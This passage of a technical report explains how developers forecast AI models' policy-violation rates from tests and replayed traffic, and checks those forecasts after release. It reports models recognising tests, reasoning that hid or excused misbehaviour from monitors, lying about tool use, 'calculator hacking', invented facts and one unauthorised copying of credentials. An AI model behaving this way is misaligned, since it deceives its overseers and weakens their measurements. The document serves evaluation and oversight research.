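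The developer can also try to make tests harder for the model to recognise as tests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a refinement method for automated audits, in which one model simulates the user and the environment and tries to draw misbehaviour out of another. The simulating model drafts several versions of each step, a copy of the tested model criticises them, and the audit continues with the version that looks most like real use.

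They then showed the tested model a complete audit next to a real conversation and asked it which was more realistic. If the audits were perfect imitations, the model would pick the audit half the time.

| Tested model | Wins for original audits | Wins for refined audits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

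Refinement helped with every model, but the audits remained easy to recognise, especially for the stronger models. Running the model inside a coding product's real software also helped. On coding tasks, this raised the figure from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates a model's awareness of being tested into awareness caused by the task and awareness caused by the test environment, and suggests that the first kind may be unavoidable. Some risks arise only in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to these models, so a model given such work has good reason to suspect a test. To isolate the environment's effect, Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits from the first messages of 50 real coding sessions. Even on these ordinary tasks, neither technique by itself raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or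 Opus 4.8.

Counting how often a model mentions a test would have made the audits seem much more realistic than their win rate does. In a separate experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, a version of the refinement method cut such mentions from 19% to under 1%, but the audits' win rate rose only from 3% to 11%. The model could therefore still pick out the audit nearly nine times in ten when asked.

The more realistic audits also produced higher scores for worrying behaviour for the two Claude models and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but lower scores for GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 refused the openly harmful requests that were common in the original audits but went along with subtler ones more often. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic actions in extreme situations that the realistic audits didn't include. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite work on Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments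 and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. A developer therefore can't tell whether a test overstates or understates the failure rate just from knowing that it is unrealistic.

Replaying real conversations through a new model, as OpenAI has done, avoids much of the simulation. It works best when the developer already has traffic from a similar product.

### The same violation rule in both places

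The developer should judge test outputs and real outputs by the same rule and give the grader the same information for both. This is hard because the person who wrote a test knows which secret is fake and what the imaginary user wanted, while a grader of real traffic has only the log.

The measured failure rate can change greatly depending on what the grader reads. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that reviews sessions for sabotage and recklessness, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. In its reasoning, the model under review kept insisting that everything was simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read this reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. If a developer graded test outputs without the reasoning and real outputs with it, the forecast would look many times too high, even though the model had behaved identically.

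Exceptions to the rule can have the same effect. The auto mode classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in that incident, but only 7% of the internal research model's actions in another. Anthropic suggests this is because the second session looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier is instructed to allow. An exception for legitimate exercises can therefore hide real violations that resemble them.

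The severity threshold in the test suite also has to match the one used for deployment. When Anthropic graded real sessions for its comparison with manual approval, it scored harm from 0 to 10 and separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Its headline rates count only unrequested harm of 7 or more, roughly the level of deleting rows from a live database. A test suite that counts every unauthorised action measures something much broader.

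To check whether the test and production graders agree, the developer can add known violations from the test to the queue of real outputs and see how many the production grader marks. In the invented example, if it marked half of them, it would report about 1,199 violations in a month that had 2,398. The developer can also send a sample of real outputs to the test grader and compare its results with the production grader's.

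### Whether a harsh battery gives an upper limit

Despite these doubts, a forecast based on an attack battery is sometimes a cautious upper figure, because the battery can be harsher than real traffic. In the invented example, the malicious failure rate is 4% with the battery's own mix and 0.75% with a mostly crude mix of real attacks. A battery weighted towards the harder classes of attack gives an upper limit, apart from sampling error, if it includes every class that arrives and the model fails at least as often in the test as in traffic within each class.

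An untested attack class can push violations above the supposed limit of 400 a month. Suppose most real attacks are crude, but 5% belong to a class that the battery leaves out and that succeeds 90% of the time. The malicious failure rate is then 5.2%, or 521 violations a month. Any share above about 3.6% would put violations over the limit. Anthropic's incidents show how such a gap arises. Its testing before release had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Even a poor score on the existing tests therefore couldn't have measured how the model would behave in that case.

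The limit also fails if the model behaves better in testing than in deployment. A harsh test can widen the gap, because extreme scenarios are easier to recognise as tests. Three of the four models that Ahlqvist and colleagues audited behaved worse when the audits became more realistic and less blunt, so the harsher-looking audits found less misbehaviour.

A harsh set of attacks also puts no limit on violations without an attacker, which make up most of the forecast in the example.

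## Checking the forecast against real traffic

Once the model is in use, the developer can count the model's policy violations in real traffic and see how far off the forecast was. This comparison is a fair test only if nobody could adjust the forecast or the counting method after seeing the result, so most of the preparation happens before release.

### Fixing the forecast in advance

Before release, the developer should write down four things:

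1. The forecast for each kind of violation, with its interval.
2. The violation rule and the exact grader, including its version and instructions.
3. Which traffic they will sample, when, and how much of it.
4. How they will score the forecast, and which simpler forecast it has to beat. An obvious choice is to assume that the previous model's rate won't change.

After release, the developer draws a random sample of requests, runs the same grader on it and compares the number of violations with the forecast. In the invented example, 100,000 random requests should contain about 24 violations. If the developer finds 24, the 95% interval is 15 to 36, or 1,500 to 3,600 violations a month.

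The sample can also reveal kinds of violation that nobody forecast. Williams and colleagues calculated in advance how common a new kind would have to be for them to find it. They assumed their audit would recognise anything that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour that appears 20 times per sample on average will appear fewer than ten times in only 0.5% of samples. They had about 700,000 conversations, so their limit was 20 in 700,000, or about 0.003%. With 100,000 requests, the limit would be 0.02%, so the developer in the example could miss a new kind of violation that happens almost 2,000 times a month.

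### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues made their forecasts with a method they call deployment simulation. They drew conversations at random from an earlier model's traffic, cut each one off after a user message, had the new model write the next answer, and graded that answer. Each forecast was the share of answers that broke a rule.

This method estimates *r* directly, without separate values for *p*, *a* and *b*. If one in a thousand of the old requests was malicious, the same is true of the replayed ones. If the developer in the example replayed 100,000 requests from an earlier model with the same kind of traffic, they would expect about 20 violations on benign requests and four on malicious ones.

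The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. GPT-5 graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden or unsafe content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or lying about what a tool returned. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results.

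### Scaling test scores by regression

To judge the simulation, Williams and colleagues needed a rival forecast based on an ordinary test suite. They used OpenAI's hand-picked Challenging Prompts and looked at how failure rates on them had been related to failure rates in traffic in earlier releases. For each kind of content, they fitted

log q = α × log x + β

where x is a model's failure rate on the test and q is its rate in real traffic. They chose α and β by least squares from three earlier models. Harassment shows how the calculation works.

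| Model | Failure rate on the test | Harassment per 100,000 real responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.1% | 32.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.4% | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.0% | 56.0 |

With x in per cent and q per 100,000, the best fit is α = 0.43 and β = 2.55, or

q = 12.8 × x^0.43

GPT-5.4 failed on 21.0% of the test prompts, so the forecast is 12.8 × 21.0^0.43, or about 47.5. (The published figure, from unrounded data, is 47.6.) The real rate was 63.4. The simulation's forecast was less accurate here, at 36.5.

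Three points are too few for a reliable line. If the errors around the harassment line are normally distributed, the 95% prediction interval extends by a factor of more than 5,000 in each direction. For sexual content, the fitted α is negative, so a worse test score lowers the forecast. GPT-5.4 had the worst score so far, so the method forecast a rate of 53.9 per 100,000, but the real rate was 110.2.

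A failure rate of zero causes a different problem because zero has no logarithm. Williams and colleagues therefore estimated the rate from K failures in N tests as (K + ½) / (N + 1), but the resulting forecasts were much too low. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the test prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and the method forecast 0.7 cases per 100,000 responses when the real rate was 11.4.

A developer who has run the same attack battery on several releases and measured violations in traffic after each can use this regression too. It accounts for *p* and the attack mix without the developer having to measure either, but only if both stay about the same across releases.

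### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation predicted the direction of change well. Across three releases and nine kinds of content, 13 rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts test for seven (54%). Three of the test's six misses involved extremism, where every model had scored 0.0% and the test therefore predicted no change. Without those three, the test was right on seven of ten. The two methods disagreed on five of the 13 changes, and the simulation was right on all five. If both methods were equally good, that would happen about 3% of the time, or more often if the cases aren't independent. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right on 20 and the test on 16.

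Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p against the K cases found in N real responses with

−[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

The score is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability. The simulation scored better than the regression for six of the nine kinds of content. In 11 of 20 categories, it also scored better than a forecast that assumed GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same, but its average score was slightly worse.

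That average depends on a few common behaviours. GPT-5.4 invented facts in 322 of every 100,000 responses. The simulation forecast 127, so GPT-5.2's rate of 268 was the closer estimate. GPT-5.4 lied about tools in 207 of every 100,000 responses, and there the simulation's forecast of 198 was much closer than GPT-5.2's rate of 65. These two results nearly cancel out. If the researchers had left invented facts off their list, the simulation would have been more accurate overall than GPT-5.2's rates.

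The simulation did better for rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate than the previous rate in eight of 11 categories. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is off by at least that factor in all of those categories. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change that much.

The researchers froze their predictions twice and later corrected two errors, so there are three versions of the results. Each number in the table is the probability that the simulation would beat its rival by at least the observed margin if it were actually no better.

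| Version | Against the previous rate | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team saw the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made entirely before release didn't clearly beat either rival. In April, Williams and colleagues improved the simulation without seeing the results. They made two corrections afterwards, both of which made the simulation look worse. One fixed a copying error that had given GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 instead of 268. They say the final 0.047 shouldn't count as confirmation, since they had already seen the results.

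OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that the median error across all three releases was a factor of 1.5. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a better forecast. The simulation was more useful for discovering the behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later audited a simulated release of that model.

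A forecast can miss because the simulated environment differs from the real one or because users send different requests to the new model. Once GPT-5.4 had its own traffic, Williams and colleagues could separate these causes by also replaying that traffic through GPT-5.4. Both replays use the same model and simulated environment, so any difference between their rates comes from the requests. Any difference between the second replay's rate and the real rate comes from the simulated environment differing from the real one.

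Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the replay of the new traffic gives 20, and the real rate is 15. The change in requests made the forecast too low by a factor of 2, and the environment raised it by a factor of 20/15, or 1.33. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.5. A developer who looked only at the total error would think the simulation more accurate than it is.

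For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the live product. They have since fixed that software.

Tools are harder to simulate, because an agent's next step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another model make up the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly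 picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Small samples also produce apparent errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a way to allow for this. If k₁ cases turn up in the simulation and k₂ in real traffic, let

k = 1 / (1/k₁ + 1/k₂)

If the true rates are equal and each sample contains n cases, the two measured rates will differ by a factor of less than e^(1.645√(2/n)) about 90% of the time. That factor is 1.6 with 24 cases in each sample and 3.2 with four. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own traffic through GPT-5.5, most of the differences for forbidden content were within this 90% range, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were not.

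### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to make their chats public. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave less.

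That is a good result for chats from 2023 and 2024, but accuracy depends on the behaviour. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a similar analysis with more models. For six behaviours that mostly concern agents and tools, including false claims to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in that analysis had at most two user messages, so agents' failures have little chance to appear. An outside auditor could use WildChat for a rough forecast of a chatbot's failures but not of a coding agent's.

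### Whether the model notices the simulation

Replayed conversations should be harder to recognise as tests than invented ones, because real users wrote them. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts by whether they came from a test. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from each traditional test. The real conversations it mislabelled mostly involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

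The team also searched the model's reasoning for thoughts about how its overseers would judge it. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 62% to 76% of conversations from alignment tests. The simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate on every measure the team tried.

Newer results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI puts less weight on the comparison with the original sessions because several models produced them. It puts more weight on a test in which a judge picked the simulated session as the real one 42.6% of the time. But Astra and Sol had the same tasks, so the difference between them can't come from the requests.

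In the main result, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. If the flags are independent, the reduction is between 30% and 70%. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had shown awareness of being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. Excluding those tasks would not remove the ones in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

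### What the study leaves out

None of the 20 categories is a security attack, such as an attempt to steal credentials. The nearest evidence comes from coding sessions inside OpenAI. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used a simulation to forecast that the model would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports increases "of similar magnitude" in its monitoring of real internal use. In one real case, the model copied cached credentials to another machine without permission. No attacker was involved, so these failures correspond to *b*, not *a*.

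Replaying old traffic is generally a better way to estimate *b*, but the attacks in that traffic were written for the old model, and attackers will change them once the new one is out. Attacks are also rare in old traffic. The hypothetical developer would expect only four malicious violations in 100,000 replayed requests, and would learn less from them than from the 40 failures in the battery. Replaying also simulates only one answer per conversation, so it can't show how an attacker would react to the new model's refusals.

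The study also excludes much of the traffic in which attacks are likely, since planted instructions often arrive in files or through agents' tools. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, the API, the Codex coding tool, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve models.

OpenAI says the method also can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In the invented example, that rate would mean 50 violations a month, which is far too many if each one exposes a customer database. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then adjusting the estimate to account for oversampling them. This still wouldn't reveal failures that depend on a feature the old model lacked.

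OpenAI supplied the models, the conversations and the graders. The predictions are in a public registry, but nobody outside the company can repeat the measurements on its private traffic.

None of the studies named so far compares a forecast of how often prompt injections succeed with the rate later observed in traffic. Such a comparison may exist elsewhere. Deployment simulation's results for harassment or invented facts can't substitute for it.

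### Why flagged sessions don't give a rate

Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 is more closely related to security, but it doesn't test a forecast. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

The overall rate can't be calculated from these figures, because Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions its system flags or how often the unflagged ones contain serious harm. If the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, and the unflagged sessions contained no serious harm, the overall rates would be 0.063% for manual approval and 0.072% for auto mode, which would reverse the ranking.

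Users also choose the mode, and those who choose auto mode may give the agent different work from those who don't. Anthropic could estimate the overall rates by grading a random sample of unflagged sessions in each mode and publishing the share of sessions that were flagged in each. To test a forecast, it would also have to state the forecast before looking at the results.

### When the forecast and the check share a grader

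The developer has to use the same grader before and after release, so the grader's errors affect both the forecast and the rate measured in real traffic, and comparing the two can't detect them.

A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean outputs, for instance, would measure the invented model's true rate of 0.024% as 0.124%. A replay before release and a sample afterwards would agree with each other, but both would give about five times the true rate. The false alarms can also hide a real change. If the true rate doubled to 0.048%, the measured rate would rise by only about a fifth, from 0.124% to 0.148%.

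In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI attributes a poor score for hateful content to translation requests, which its rules allow. If the grader had also counted these requests as violations in real traffic, the forecast would have looked accurate. OpenAI also says that its grader for invented facts has lower precision, and that category had a large effect on whether the simulation beat GPT-5.2's rates.

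A shared grader is an even bigger problem if its errors differ between models. OpenAI's monitor judged Astra and Sol partly by their reasoning. According to OpenAI, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects.

Replacing the grader with a similar one is a weak check. Sheahan and Carroll had a GPT-5-based judge rank 15 models from four companies and worried that the judge might favour OpenAI's models. An older OpenAI model gave almost the same ranking, but it could share that bias. The invented developer should keep the frozen grader for the comparison and have people separately check some of its decisions on both the simulated and the real outputs.

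### Sampling traffic when violations are rare

As with *p*, the developer needs about 61 cases to measure the violation rate to within a quarter of its value. At the forecast rate of 0.024%, they would need to sample about 256,000 random requests to find that many violations. A model can grade all of these requests, and people can then read everything it flags and a random sample of the rest, as in the stratified audit for *p*.

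Sampling risky traffic more heavily reduces the work. Suppose a fifth of requests use tools and 0.1% of those lead to a violation, while the rate for the others is 0.005%. Together these make 0.024%. The developer grades 50,000 requests of each kind and should find about 50 violations with tools and two or three without. Tool requests make up half the sample but a fifth of traffic, so each violation there counts as 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Each of the others counts as 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The estimate is

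(50 × 0.4 + 2.5 × 1.6) / 100,000 = 0.024%

and it is as precise as one from about 167,000 requests drawn at random.

The sample should cover several weeks. Williams and colleagues sampled traffic for two weeks, starting a week after GPT-5.4's release. For earlier models, they found that a typical rate varied more from week to week within a release than between releases, perhaps partly because OpenAI had updated the models' instructions. They concluded that a simulation should probably replay the most recent traffic available.

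### Updating the forecast

Suppose the invented developer grades 100,000 random requests in the first month and finds 36 violations instead of the expected 24. That implies between 2,500 and 5,000 violations a month, so the point forecast of 2,398 was probably too low. But the new estimate is well within the forecast's 95% range of 600 to 9,800. The forecast was imprecise but not wrong, and the developer can now use real data to narrow it.

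The developer should first sort the violations by source, because the remedy depends on it. Suppose 33 came from benign requests, where the forecast was 20, and three from malicious ones, where it was four. The malicious count is no surprise, so the developer needs to revise *b*. The forecast described *b* by the distribution Beta(1.5, 4,999.5). Adding 33 violations and 99,867 benign requests without one gives

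Beta(34.5, 104,866.5)

The new estimate is about 3,300 benign violations a month, with a 95% range of 2,300 to 4,500. Before release, the range was 220 to 9,300.

Adding the counts together assumes that the test inputs and real requests have the same failure rate. This assumption hardly matters here, because there are 20 times as many real requests as tests. If the test suite is larger than the sample of real requests, the developer should give the test results less weight or leave them out.

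Older traffic should count for less as well, since users and attackers change. Each month the developer can multiply the old parameters by a discount d before adding K new violations among N requests:

α_new = d × α_old + K

β_new = d × β_old + N − K

With d = 0.5 and samples of equal size, the estimate depends on roughly the last two months of traffic.

Past errors can also improve the forecast for the next release. The table adds up the rates per 100,000 responses that Williams and colleagues published for nine kinds of forbidden content. Responses that break two rules count twice.

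| Release | Forecast | Observed | Observed / forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 182 | 233 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 141 | 225 | 1.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 274 | 1.32 |

The simulation's forecast was too low every time. The geometric mean of the first two ratios is 1.43. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by it gives 297, which is 8% too high instead of 24% too low. Two earlier releases are little evidence for a correction, but an error that is always in the same direction is worth correcting. The factor applies to the total, and it makes the forecasts for some categories worse.

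Another correction uses a simulation of the old model on its own traffic. If the simulation has the same bias for both models, it cancels out in

new forecast = old model's real rate × (simulated rate of new model / simulated rate of old model)

Multiplying the older model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the older model's is meant to correct for error that the two simulations share. For harassment, GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0, and the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. The corrected forecast for GPT-5.4 is 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 = 54.4, which is closer to its real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. Across the nine kinds of content, the correction lowers the median error from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.25, but it makes four forecasts worse. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI compares simulated rates with each other for the same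 reason.

Both corrections only work if measurements are comparable between releases. OpenAI changed its simulation so much after GPT-5.5 that it couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for that model. A developer who improves the simulation or the grader should therefore run the old version alongside the new one for at least one release.
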